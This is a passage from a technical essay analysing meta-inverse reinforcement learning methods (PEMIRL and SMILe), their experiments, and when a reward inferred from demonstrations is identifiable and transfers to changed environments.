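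The expert's steps in step 6 also need a value of m, because D takes m as input. PEMIRL computes it by applying q to the trajectory the steps come from, so it needs no task labels. But PEMIRL does not constrain two demonstrations of the same task to have the same m.

Suppose the demonstrations lead to goals A and B, and the expert sometimes moves slowly and sometimes fast. The inference network may assign four values of m, one for each combination of goal and speed. The discriminator then compares slow runs with slow demonstrations and fast runs with fast ones, and the policy can match all four combinations. The mutual information term also pushes training toward this arrangement, because four equally common kinds of run can carry log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats about m, twice as much as two kinds can. The learned reward may then include the speed of a particular demonstration as part of the task.

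The loop discourages q from encoding where a demonstration started. If each run in step 3 starts at a new random position, that position contains no information about m, so q predicts m better in step 4 when its output doesn't depend on it. The loop doesn't discourage q from encoding speed or choice of route, because the policy can reproduce both.

If the demonstrations were grouped by task, a system could infer m from one recording and pair it with steps from another recording of the same task, so encoding details specific to one recording in m would help little. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) trains a discriminator in roughly this way. The discriminator takes a demonstration and a single step as input, and learns to accept expert steps from the same task and reject those from other tasks. This requires knowing which demonstrations belong to the same task, whereas PEMIRL was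 designed for collections without that information.

### How much comes from imitation

Yu and colleagues initialized q with weights trained in Meta-IL, one of their imitation baselines, and started PEMIRL's policy from random weights. In Meta-IL, q infers m from a demonstration, and a policy learns by behavioural cloning to predict the actions in that same demonstration, given m. The folder name of the maze model they released indicates 1,000 epochs of this pretraining.

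The system therefore learns an initial version of the task variable m before it learns any reward. Cloning makes m encode whatever helps to predict the expert's actions, which includes the goal but can also include the speed and the route. The adversarial stage then attaches a reward to each value of m, and it may also change what the values mean. How much it changes them is unclear, because the published ablations vary the size of m, the mutual information term and the randomness of the dynamics, but not the initialization of q. PEMIRL probably learns to tell tasks apart mostly by imitation.

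Imitation continues during the adversarial stage. Alongside the AIRL reward, Yu and colleagues trained the policy to predict the expert's actions given the inferred m, with a weight of 0.01 on this loss, and found that it sped up training. The extra loss matters most for policy generalization, which tests the trained policy itself, so a good return may be partly due to cloning. In reward adaptation, a new policy replaces the old one, and cloning can have affected f only indirectly. The loss also moves the policy away from the optimum in Lemma 1, unless the expert's behaviour already matches p_f.

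The factor of 0.1 on the mutual information term probably has little effect on q. Yu's team trained q with the optimiser Adam, whose steps barely depend on the gradient's overall scale, and in the pseudocode q is trained only on this term. The factor mainly weakens the term's influence on f, where it competes with the discriminator's loss. A weaker influence may be enough if the pretrained q already separates the tasks, because the discriminator can then use m from the start.

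Finally, they kept the policy's runs from the previous 20 iterations and reused them as negative examples, to stop the discriminator from overfitting to the latest batch. Each stored run keeps the m it was generated with. If q's coding has changed since then, the same m can stand for one goal in an old run and another in a new demonstration. Reusing old runs is therefore safer when the coding is fairly stable, which is another reason to pretrain q.

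### Using the reward on a new task

After meta-training, q and f stay fixed. For reward adaptation, Yu and colleagues apply q to one demonstration of a held-out task, draw a value m̂, and train a new policy with TRPO, using f(s, a, m̂) as the reward. They use the true reward only to score the finished policy. In the maze test on their project page, the wall moves after the demonstration and before the new policy is trained.

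A wrong m̂ is hard to detect because the new policy, unlike a PEARL agent, never receives the true reward. It receives only the rewards that f assigns under m̂, so if m̂ represents the wrong goal, f rewards the policy for going to that goal. Training for millions of steps doesn't correct this, because it provides no information about what the demonstrator wanted.

Errors in f are also permanent once meta-training ends. During meta-training, the discriminator lowers the reward wherever the policy strays from the expert's behaviour. This correction stops at test time, so a policy that finds a state with an undeservedly high reward can keep collecting it. A changed environment makes this more likely, because the new route may pass through states that were rare in training. Liu and Zhang blame this kind of exploitation for the low success rate (14.6%) in their tests of DVD, a method that trains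 a discriminator on demonstrations alone and then freezes it. PEMIRL's reward is at least trained against a policy before it is frozen. Liu and Zhang's own method keeps updating the reward alongside the policy, but they acknowledge that this reward cannot then be reused to train another policy from scratch.

### Few demonstrations, a lot of practice

A conference reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper asked how long the agent has to train on a new task, and whether this is any better than learning from scratch. Their appendix gives the costs in simulation steps:

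| | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-training | about 32 million | about 13.8 million |
| New policy on the inferred reward, changed environment | 5.4 million | 18 million |
| New policy on the true reward, changed environment | 4 million | 15 million |

Training on the inferred reward took 35% more steps than training on the true reward in the maze, and 20% more on the ant. It also led to lower returns than the expert's. PEMIRL therefore saves someone from writing a reward for the new task, but it doesn't reduce the training needed. On a physical robot taking 20 steps per second, the maze's 5.4 million steps would take 75 hours, and the ant's 18 million would take more than ten days. Every new goal in a changed environment needs its own policy, so thirty goals in the maze would take 162 million steps, about five times as many as meta-training.

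Meta-training PEMIRL took about 2 hours on one graphics processor for the maze and 40 hours for the ant. Meta-InfoGAIL, an imitation baseline that does not aim to recover a reward, needed about 28 million steps for the maze and 12 million for the ant. Learning the reward added roughly 15% to those step counts. These figures exclude training the experts on the true reward.

Demonstrations and practice address different sources of error. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) separates error due to having few demonstrations from error due to an imperfect search for a policy. PEMIRL reduces the first by using demonstrations of other tasks, but it still has to search for a policy. According to *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, inverse reinforcement learning in general needs little expert data but may, in the worst case, need an exponential amount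 of practice, partly because it has to improve the policy again each time the reward changes. PEMIRL does this repeated work during meta-training. On a new task the reward is fixed, so only one reinforcement learning problem remains.

Meta-training is worthwhile only if there are enough new tasks to use it on. Liu and Zhang tested PEMIRL with one target task at a time, on nine simulated tasks that included a maze, stacking blocks and opening a drawer. With a fixed training budget and between 2 and 25 demonstrations of the target task, its average success rate was 11.0%, compared with 40.7% for a cloned policy that took a demonstration as input. They attributed PEMIRL's result to meta-training, which required it to practice on the other tasks as well.

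Two other features of the comparison probably lowered PEMIRL's score. Most of the tasks had different dynamics, which breaks one of PEMIRL's basic assumptions. Liu and Zhang also gave the other methods, but not PEMIRL, a policy pretrained by behavioural cloning, because they said cloning cannot pretrain a policy that depends on an inferred task variable. But Meta-IL uses cloning to train such a policy, and the original PEMIRL took its inference network from Meta-IL. The low score is good evidence that PEMIRL is a poor choice when only one task matters, but weaker evidence about the reward it would learn with its usual pretraining and a larger budget.

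## How SMILe conditions imitation on demonstrations, and what its tests measured

SMILe (Scalable Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning; Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) produces only a policy, whereas PEMIRL, published the same year, produces a conditional reward on which a new policy can later be trained. SMILe's policy takes demonstrations as an extra input and imitates the expert who made them. Like PEMIRL, SMILe is based on AIRL, but it keeps AIRL's way of training a policy and drops the part that stores a reward. An unrelated older method, Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning, has the same acronym and appears in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010).

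### Matching where the expert goes

Suppose a policy runs many times and someone counts how often each combination of state and action occurs. These frequencies are the policy's *state-action distribution*, ρ_π(s, a), and the expert has a corresponding distribution ρ_E(s, a). In SMILe both depend on a *context* C, which in all the experiments consists of one or more demonstrations of the task. Training looks for the policy that minimises

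E[KL(ρ_π(s, a|C) ‖ ρ_E(s, a|C))],

where the expectation averages over tasks and contexts. No reward appears in this objective. The context doesn't have to be a demonstration either. Ghasemipour's team mention written instructions and pictures of a goal as alternatives, though they did not test them.

If a context fits several tasks, ρ_E(s, a|C) is an average over those tasks, weighted by how likely each one is. The best policy under SMILe's objective matches this average, so it reproduces the uncertainty about the task instead of acting on the most likely task. Suppose a demonstration leaves an 80% chance that the expert was heading for goal A and a 20% chance that it was heading for goal B. The policy then goes to A on 80% of its runs and to B on the rest, so it chooses correctly 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Always going to A would be correct 80% of the time.

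Unlike behavioural cloning, matching the whole distribution penalises a policy for drifting into states that the expert did not visit. The same three researchers studied this difference on single tasks in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019). They showed that AIRL trains a policy by minimising the same divergence as above, without the context. With four demonstrations of a running half-cheetah, their version of AIRL scored 8,043 and cloning scored −62. They then swapped the two distributions inside the divergence, which changes the kinds of mistake that are penalised most heavily, and AIRL scored almost the same, 7,924. The advantage over cloning therefore seems to come from matching the expert's states.

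### Training the encoder through the discriminator

SMILe has three main networks. A *context encoder* turns the demonstrations in C into a vector, which has the same role as PEMIRL's task variable m. The discriminator D(s, a, C) and the policy both take this vector as input. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw some training tasks and a context for each, run the policy with these contexts, and add the runs to a separate store, or *replay buffer*, for each task.
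2. Update the discriminator and the encoder, so that D rises on steps from a task's expert demonstrations and falls on steps from the same task's buffer. Both kinds of step come with a context from that task.
3. Update the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D), leaving the encoder unchanged.

Steps 2 and 3 alternate several times before the policy produces new runs. As in PEARL, the encoder's output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so it can treat several demonstrations as a set.

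Only the discriminator's errors train the encoder. Ghasemipour's team chose this because the discriminator receives both expert steps and policy steps, while the policy would have to learn what matters in a demonstration from its reward alone. This also avoids the need for a second encoder. PEMIRL's inference network, by contrast, is pretrained by cloning and then learns by identifying the m that produced the policy's own runs.

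The fork from the earlier examples shows why SMILe needs no mutual information term. Early in training, the policy turns each way half the time, and so do the experts for A and B combined. A discriminator that ignores the context can therefore do no better than output 0.5, which gives an average logarithmic loss of 0.693. One that uses the context can output 0.67 for a left turn in task A and 0 for a right turn, which lowers the loss to 0.477. Minimizing this loss directly pushes the encoder to distinguish the two tasks. In PEMIRL, the discriminator's loss provides no such correction when the inference network confuses the tasks.

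This incentive exists only because the demonstrations are grouped by task. In SMILe, the demonstration in the context and the expert steps in step 2 must be known to come from the same task, whereas PEMIRL accepts an unsorted collection. Grouping also gives the encoder little incentive to record quirks of a single demonstration, such as a slow start. Only PEMIRL's objective includes mutual information between the task variable and the trajectories, although *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes both methods as maximising it.

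SMILe also allows the dynamics to differ between tasks, which PEMIRL's problem statement rules out. SMILe's discriminator gets no description of the environment, so it has to rely on the context for that information. This is reasonable if a demonstration shows how the expert's body responds to its actions, but a written instruction would not contain this.

### Reusing old runs

AIRL and GAIL need fresh runs after every policy update, so training on dozens of tasks takes a lot of environment interaction. SMILe instead reuses old runs, following *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018). That paper noted that GAIL can need as many as 25 million environment steps, and its method reduced the steps needed by a factor of 10 on average. SMILe trains its policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn from old data and, like the maximum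 entropy model, rewards randomness.

With replay buffers, the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of past policies instead of the current policy. Suppose the expert always turns left at a fork, the current policy does so 90% of the time, and left turns make up half of the turns in the buffer. If visits to the fork are equally frequent in all three, the score for a left turn should be log(1/0.9), about 0.11. The buffer instead gives log(1/0.5), about 0.69, which has the right sign but is too large.

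Importance weights would correct this by weighting each stored step by how likely the current policy is to produce it. They are hard to estimate, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that training worked well without them. Ghasemipour's team also left them out and reported no harm to the policy's performance. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) cautions that imitation isn't guaranteed to succeed without them, especially when the buffer's data is far from what the current policy would produce.

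### Learning from states alone

Ghasemipour's team also trained a version that never sees the expert's actions. Its discriminator compares pairs of successive states (s, s′) instead of states and actions. Pairs carry more information than single states. For example, runners going clockwise and anticlockwise round a track pass through the same positions, but in opposite orders. Cloning is impossible without actions to copy, but SMILe's policy can still find suitable actions by practising until its states change in the same way as the expert's.

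In the experiments below, this version does about as well as the full one, so it could in principle use recordings of positions and speeds without the motor commands.

### The score disappears when training succeeds

The reward in step 3 has the same formula as AIRL's, but the discriminator, like GAIL's, has no π inside it. For a fixed policy, its best possible output is

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π),

where both distributions depend on C. Dividing D by 1 − D leaves ρ_E/ρ_π, so

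log D − log(1 − D) = log(ρ_E / ρ_π).

The average of this score over the policy's own steps is the negative of the divergence that SMILe minimises. The score is positive where the policy goes less often than the expert and negative where it goes more often. It is zero everywhere once the two distributions match.

Suppose the expert turns left at the fork 90% of the time. The scores during training would be:

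| Policy turns left | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 70% | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

The task stays the same throughout, but the score changes with the policy and ends at zero for both turns. A new policy trained on the final score would turn each way half the time, because the scores are equal and soft actor-critic adds a bonus for randomness. AIRL's unsplit f would instead end at log 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for left and log 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for right. A new policy trained on f with the same entropy weight would turn left 90% of the time.

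SMILe's score may not reach exactly zero, because its replay buffers may still hold many early runs. In that case, the score stays positive where the expert goes and those runs did not. This leftover score might guide a new policy for a while, but it is not a stable description of the task because it depends on how the old policy learned and how many old runs the buffer keeps.

One could still use log π(a|s, C) from SMILe's trained policy as a reward. It would estimate the same quantity as AIRL's unsplit f, but it would be just as unreliable if the environment changed, and SMILe has no counterpart to AIRL's state-only term.

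Ghasemipour's team acknowledge, of adversarial methods that recover only a policy, that "it would be more accurate to refer to them as Imitation Learning algorithms". They argue that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is defined by matching distributions, not by recovering a reward. SMILe belongs to the field by that definition, but its results can't show that it inferred a reward.

Later work also distinguishes adversarial imitation from recovering a reward. In *f-IRL* (2020), Ni, Sikchi and colleagues wrote that the reward from a converged adversarial imitation method cannot be used to train a new policy from scratch. *TAD* (2026) uses the same transformation of the discriminator's output in robot control and distinguishes this transformation from AIRL's full architecture for recovering a reward.

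### Speeds between the training speeds

In the first experiment, a simulated half-cheetah had to run at a target speed for 1,000 steps, starting from a standstill. The 31 training speeds ran from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1. The 30 test speeds were the midpoints between neighboring training speeds, from 0.05 to 2.95. A context was one to four demonstrations from an expert that was given the target speed.

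The main baseline, Meta-BC, uses SMILe's encoder and policy networks but trains them by behavioural cloning. A stronger baseline, Meta-DAgger, runs its own policy and queries the expert for the action it would take in each state the policy reaches. This corrects the compounding errors of cloning, but the expert must remain available throughout training and answer a very large number of queries.

The results are average differences between the actual speed and the target:

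| Demonstrations per training task | SMILe | SMILe, states only | Meta-BC | Meta-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, every 20th step | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.931 | – |
| 16, every 20th step | 0.125 | 0.113 | 0.643 | – |
| 64, every 20th step | 0.102 | 0.121 | 0.468 | – |
| 64, all steps | 0.118 | 0.138 | 0.340 | 0.082 |

A policy that ignored the context and always ran the cheetah at 1.5 would have an average error of 0.75 on these test speeds. With four demonstrations per task, Meta-BC did worse than this. SMILe's error was less than a quarter of 0.75, so it clearly used its context.

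Keeping only every 20th step makes the problem harder for cloning. Kostrikov and colleagues, who did the same on single tasks, wrote that they did it to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets full trajectories. The gap between SMILe's error of 0.181 and Meta-BC's 0.931 therefore reflects the choice of data as well as the methods. A gap remains with full trajectories, though. Meta-BC gets 320 times as many expert steps in the last row as in the first, and its error of 0.340 is still almost twice SMILe's in the first row.

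The test gives much less evidence about whether SMILe inferred a new speed. A system that recognised the closest training speed and ran at exactly that speed would always have an error of 0.05, which is lower than every figure in the table. SMILe may well have interpolated between the training speeds, but average errors of 0.10 or more cannot show that it did.

Adding more demonstrations to the context made little difference here, which makes sense because a short stretch of steady running is enough to show the target speed.

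### Directions between the training directions

The second experiment used a four-legged ant that started at the centre of a circle of radius 2 and had 100 steps to reach a target on the edge. The 32 training targets were 11.25° apart, and the 16 test targets again lay midway between neighbouring training targets. The context was a single demonstration. Ghasemipour's team trained a separate expert for each target because they found it difficult to train one that was good at all of them.

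Both versions of SMILe came close to most of the test targets, while Meta-BC barely approached most of them. Meta-DAgger did about as well as SMILe. The results were similar with 4, 16 and 64 demonstrations per training task. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not solve this task, so the demonstrations were also useful for finding the targets.

As with the speeds, an ant that only recognised the nearest training target and walked towards it would have scored well. That target is only about 0.2 from the test target, a tenth of the circle's radius. The measure was the smallest distance between the ant and the test target during the run, so the ant didn't have to stop there.

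One of the NeurIPS (2019) reviewers asked for tests of extrapolation, because these two experiments test only interpolation. The cheetah could train on speeds up to 2 and then get a demonstration at 3, or the ant could train on targets in one half of the circle and then get a target in the other half. A method that only recognised the nearest training task would then make a large error. The same reviewer called the cloning baseline rather weak, and another had asked for comparisons with other methods that learn across tasks. The meta-review recommended acceptance, citing the additional experiments in the authors' response.

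### Walkers with one goal and different bodies

The tasks in the third experiment differed in their dynamics. Ghasemipour's team randomised several physical properties of a simulated two-legged walker to make 50 training tasks and 25 test tasks, and trained a separate expert for each task. Each training task had 32 demonstrations, which kept only every 20th step, and the context was a single demonstration.

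Some of the modified walkers were harder to control than others, so the researchers calculated a relative score for each method as well as its return. This score places the method's performance on a scale where a policy trained only on the unmodified walker scores 0 and the task's own expert scores 1.

| | Return | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| SMILe | 3,106.6 | 0.710 |
| SMILe, states only | 3,159.3 | 0.738 |
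| Meta-DAgger | 2,404.1 | 0.275 |
| Meta-BC | 1,289.9 | −0.403 |

In SMILe's best result, the policy adapted to an unfamiliar body after one demonstration, with no practice on that body, and came much closer to the expert than a policy trained on the standard walker. Meta-BC did worse than that standard policy.

SMILe also beat Meta-DAgger, even though Meta-DAgger used orders of magnitude more answers from the experts. Ghasemipour's team suggest that when the dynamics vary, small errors in copying actions can make a walker fall over. A policy that has to match the expert's states is trained directly to stay upright, because it cannot reach the expert's later states after a fall. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it separately.

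The walker tests provide no evidence of reward inference, however, because all 75 tasks have the same reward. Every expert was trying to walk, so the demonstrations differed only because the bodies did. A reward learner could have ignored the context and still had the correct reward for every test task. SMILe had to infer from the demonstration how to move, which is useful in robotics but is a different ability from working out what someone wants.

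### A rule that takes several demonstrations

Only the fourth experiment is designed so that a single demonstration isn't enough to identify the task. The ant sees two points, each given as four numbers. A flat boundary through the origin divides the four-dimensional space into a positive and a negative side, with one point on each side. The ant should walk to one target if the first point is on the positive side, and to another target otherwise. The boundary defines the task, and the ant has to infer it from one to eight demonstrations, each showing one pair of points and the target the expert chose.

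Ghasemipour's team trained on 64 boundaries with 16 demonstrations each and tested on 32 new boundaries. Each episode lasted 50 steps, and coming within 0.5 of a target counted as the ant's decision.

| | Correct target | No decision |
|---|---|---|
| SMILe | 68% | 2% |
| SMILe, states only | 65% | 1% |
| Meta-DAgger | 67% | 14% |
| Meta-BC | 50% | 0% |

Meta-BC always reached a target but chose the correct one no more often than chance, so it had learned to walk but not to use the demonstrations. SMILe did use them, and because the two targets were the same in every task, it could not succeed by copying the demonstrated route. It had to connect the numbers with the choice of target. This is the best evidence in the paper that SMILe can extract something more abstract than a way of moving.

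The connection was weak, though. A simple rule that uses only one demonstration does better. It subtracts the negative point from the positive one and the new second point from the new first point, then chooses the first target if the two differences point in broadly the same direction. By a rough calculation, this rule is right about 75% of the time, while SMILe was right 68% of the time with contexts of up to eight demonstrations. The overall rate therefore doesn't establish that SMILe combined information from several demonstrations, which is what Ghasemipour's team concluded. A reviewer had asked for the score of an ordinary linear classifier on the same examples, which would have made this easier to judge.

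Part of the shortfall may come from the objective. A policy that matches the expert distribution should mix its choices when the context leaves the boundary uncertain, and this lowers its success rate even if it uses all the information in the demonstrations.

Meta-DAgger had a similar success rate to SMILe, but it more often failed to reach a target in time. If the percentages count all episodes, it was right in 78% of the episodes in which it made a decision, compared with 69% for SMILe, so it seems to have learned the rule somewhat better.

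### The test that is missing

All four experiments test policy generalization, and none tests reward adaptation by training a new policy on the discriminator's final score. The derivation above suggests that such adaptation would fail, and most completely if the original training had succeeded.

Ni and colleagues ran this kind of test on single tasks. They learned a reward from one demonstration, trained a new policy on it from scratch, and measured the policy's true return as a fraction of the expert's. Their own method, built to produce a fixed reward, scored 0.82 to 1.02 on four simulated robots. A version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning scored 0.79 to 0.96. A policy trained on AIRL's reward scored −0.03 on the half-cheetah, and they did not test AIRL's rewards on the robots where its own policy had failed.

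Their results also suggest a reason to drop AIRL's reward structure. With one demonstration, AIRL's own policy reached only 0.19 of the expert's return on the half-cheetah and almost nothing on the other three robots. The variant that Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu derived, which learns no reward, reached between 0.49 and 0.94. The comparison may be unfair to AIRL, because Ni and colleagues reimplemented it with a different reinforcement learning algorithm and could not get it to work well even after extensive tuning.

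## What reward a single demonstration can determine

A demonstration alone can't guarantee that an inferred reward will lead to the right behaviour in a changed environment, because rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another.

### One policy, many rewards

Suppose a learner knew the expert's exact action probabilities in every state, which is far more than one demonstration reveals. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that this would still leave the reward wide open. Pick any number v(s) for each state. If the expert's entropy bonus has a weight of 1, the reward

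r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

makes the expert's policy π optimal. Here s′ is the next state, E averages over the states that the action can lead to, and γ is the discount factor. Under this reward, v(s) is the value of each state, meaning the future reward, entropy bonus included, that the expert can expect from there. The same behaviour is therefore compatible with any values at all.

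On a floor of 900 squares with four possible moves, a reward consists of 3,600 numbers, one for each move in each square. The policy provides only 2,700 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each square add up to 1. This leaves 900 free numbers in the reward, one for each square.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes such a reward as only partially identifiable, meaning that several candidates fit equally well even with unlimited data. How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. The ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, because all the rewards in the formula above yield π there.

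### How AIRL's reward absorbs the environment

Setting every v(s) to zero gives r = log π, which is what AIRL's f equals at its optimum. The true reward corresponds to a different choice, in which v is the true value function V. Rearranging the formula for that choice gives

log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

The right-hand side is the *advantage* of the action, or how good the action is compared with the value of the state. For a push to the left, it combines the true reward for the step with the progress that the push brings in this particular maze, and AIRL without a split learns this combination.

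The extra terms are an example of shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward for some potential Φ. Over a run, each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can't influence it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

This holds in any environment, provided that Φ is evaluated at the state the agent actually reaches. A reward that depends only on the state and the action fails this condition when the environment's transitions change, because the old next state is built into it. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From the start, button a leads to room A and button b to room B, and both rooms lead back to the start. Leaving A earns 1 point and leaving B loses 1 point. A learner could instead assign the gain to pressing a and the loss to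 pressing b, since the best policy is the same. If the buttons' destinations are then swapped, the best choice under the true reward is b, but an agent following the learned reward still presses a and goes to room B every time.

In randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, AIRL recovered the true reward when Fu and colleagues let the learned reward depend only on the state. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned the advantage instead, and after the transitions changed, a policy trained on it was only slightly better than random.

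### When the split reward recovers the true one

Yu and colleagues adopt Fu's remedy for PEMIRL and add the task variable to each part:

f = r(s, m) + γh(s′, m) − h(s, m).

As in AIRL, the network r does not take the action as input, and the network h supplies a potential that can absorb the shaping. PEMIRL's published test procedure trains the new policy on all of f, including h. Keeping h is harmless even after the wall has moved, because h takes the real next state as input. Whether the reward transfers therefore depends on r.

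For a single task, Fu and colleagues proved that r equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the true value function plus a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does r.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- All states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.
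- Training reaches the optimum, so f equals the expert's advantage at every transition.

The proof compares the learned f with the true advantage. Since both have the same form,

r(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r*(s) + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r* is the true reward. Moving everything that depends on s to one side shows that h − V must be the same at every state that s can lead to. The links extend this equality to all states, so h − V is constant, and r − r* must be constant too.

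Suppose a piece on a chessboard has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, so that black squares lead only to white ones and vice versa. No state leads to both colours, so black squares aren't linked to white ones. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward on black squares and subtracting 1 on white squares changes the total by 0 for runs that start on black and by −1 for runs that start on white, whatever the moves. The demonstrations therefore can't reveal the error. But in a new environment where the piece may also wait, the altered reward encourages waiting on black squares. If the piece could already wait during the demonstrations, all the squares would be linked and the ambiguity would disappear.

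Cao and colleagues criticised Fu's conditions for leaving the role of actions imprecise. In their counterexample, the only action can lead at random to any state. All states are linked, but the expert has no choices to make, so watching it reveals nothing about the reward. Cao and colleagues proved that linked states are both necessary and sufficient when transitions are deterministic, and also when transitions are random, if each state has as many independent actions as it has possible next states. The criticism therefore affects a more general theorem in Fu's paper, which allows random transitions, but not the deterministic result.

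The restriction to states is harder to satisfy. Cao and colleagues showed that a given policy need not have a reward that depends only on the state. For example, the reward of an expert that saves effort may also depend on the action. The true reward in PEMIRL's maze combines the distance to the goal with a penalty for moving too fast. If that penalty depends on the action rather than on a speed recorded in the state, the maze doesn't quite meet the restriction.

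The theorem also requires the expert's action probabilities in every state, while one demonstration shows only one action in each of a few states. During meta-training, other demonstrations can provide some of the missing information. But PEMIRL does no adversarial training on a held-out task, so the theorem doesn't cover f at a new value of m, where the network interpolates or extrapolates from the training tasks.

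### One path, two purposes

Imagine a room with a wall across it that leaves a single gap on the left. An expert starts below the wall and takes eight steps through the gap to a point above it, where the run ends. There are at least two ways to explain this path:

- *Reach this point.* Every step costs 1, and arriving at the point earns 10.
- *Pass through this gap.* Every step costs 1, and going up through the left gap earns 10, which the agent loses again if it goes back down.

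Both rewards give the demonstrated path a total of 2. Any other run that ends at the point must also go through the gap, so the two rewards give it equal totals as well. More demonstrations in this room would not help tell the rewards apart.

Now the wall slides a little to the left. The left gap narrows but stays open, and a second gap appears on the right. The point is only four steps away through the second gap.

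| Route | Total for reaching the point | Total for passing through the left gap |
|---|---|---|
| Left, 8 steps | 2 | 2 |
| Right, 4 steps | 6 | −4 |

A policy trained on the reward for the point takes the short route, while one trained on the reward for the gap still takes the long one. But if the wall slides far enough to close the left gap, neither policy can collect the gap bonus, and both go right because each step subtracts 1 from the reward until the run ends. Whether moving the wall exposes a wrong reward therefore depends on where the wall goes.

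In PEMIRL's split, the network h could give every position above the wall a potential of 10, which would reproduce this particular bonus in the original room. After the wall moves, crossing on the right would earn the same 10 points, so the bonus would no longer favour the left.

The split still allows some preferences for the gap. The network r could add half a point for standing in the gap. Since each step subtracts 1 point, an expert with this reward would still move on without waiting, and the recorded path would look the same. Only the expert's behaviour in other runs, such as how often it lingers in the gap, could rule out this bonus.

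### What meta-training can settle

Demonstrations of a hundred goals above the wall would all pass through the same gap. They would show that the experts go to different places, but not whether they all also value the gap itself. By Cao's count, each task adds one free value per square, so a hundred tasks on a floor of 900 squares leave 90,000 free values. Adding tasks does not reduce this number as long as each task has its own unrestricted reward. Making the reward depend only on the state can reduce it to one constant per task, if the conditions of the theorem hold.

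Meta-training helps by restricting the rewards that the system can choose from. PEMIRL uses one network for all tasks, so only the task variable m can make its reward differ between them. In the maze, m consists of a few numbers. A new demonstration can move the inferred goal, but it can't change the general shape of the reward, which was fixed during meta-training.

PEMIRL can infer a useful reward from one demonstration if the new task belongs to the family of tasks it was trained on. Suppose every training expert wanted to reach a point, and the new expert is a guard checking whether a gap is clear. PEMIRL will probably infer that the guard wanted to reach the point where he happened to stop. The demonstration doesn't contradict this, and the family may not contain a reward for checking gaps. If half of the training experts had been guards who turned back after the gap, the same network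 might have learned to distinguish the two purposes.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how much it can help to restrict the family of possible rewards. They studied a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, with 400 states and 20 actions. Observing two experts under different conditions did not identify an arbitrary reward. But once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), observing the same two experts was enough to determine all three weights exactly.

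In that example, the researchers knew the right three quantities in advance. PEMIRL has to learn its family of rewards from ambiguous demonstrations, so every reward in the family could include a preference for the gap.

### The same expert in different environments

The wall example also suggests that watching the same expert again after the wall has moved would better resolve the ambiguity. If the expert goes right, it wants to reach the point, and if it still goes left, it wants to pass through the gap.

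Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner who can choose any dynamics can reconstruct the reward as fully as theory allows, using a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough. A candidate reward must then explain both policies, so a set of values that fits one environment must have a matching set that fits the other. If the environments differ enough, only the true reward and versions of it shifted by a constant can explain both policies. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they discount the future at different, known rates.

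Rolland and colleagues turned this into a checkable condition. The equations that link the two sets of values can be written as a matrix with two columns per state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank is one less than its number of columns. In all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states, the rank was the required 35. The condition also held for a grid of 100 squares where the agent's moves went astray with different probabilities in the two environments.

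Some rewards can't be identified no matter how many experts are observed. For example, a bonus on windy days won't change the behaviour of an expert that can't influence the wind. But a reward can transfer without being fully identified. In a windy grid, four experts facing different wind patterns gave Rolland and colleagues enough information to train an optimal policy under new winds.

These results assume perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that when this knowledge is only approximate, the recovered reward can be badly wrong even if the rank condition holds. In its example, two experts are rewarded for being in one of two states, but their actions have almost no effect on where they go next. Their environments differ just enough to satisfy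 the rank condition. Because the actions matter so little, reversing the sign of the reward still explains both experts almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the actions do matter, a policy trained on the reversed reward goes to the wrong state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the environments are instead of just checking the rank. With two sufficiently different environments and accurate enough data, the reward transfers to any dynamics. With one expert, they can guarantee transfer only to small changes in the dynamics. Moving a wall completely changes the outcome of some moves, so this guarantee probably wouldn't be much use in the maze.

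Experts' different discount factors are also less helpful when they are unknown. In a small example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), every pair of assumed discount factors had its own reward that reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of these rewards generalized poorly to new tasks.

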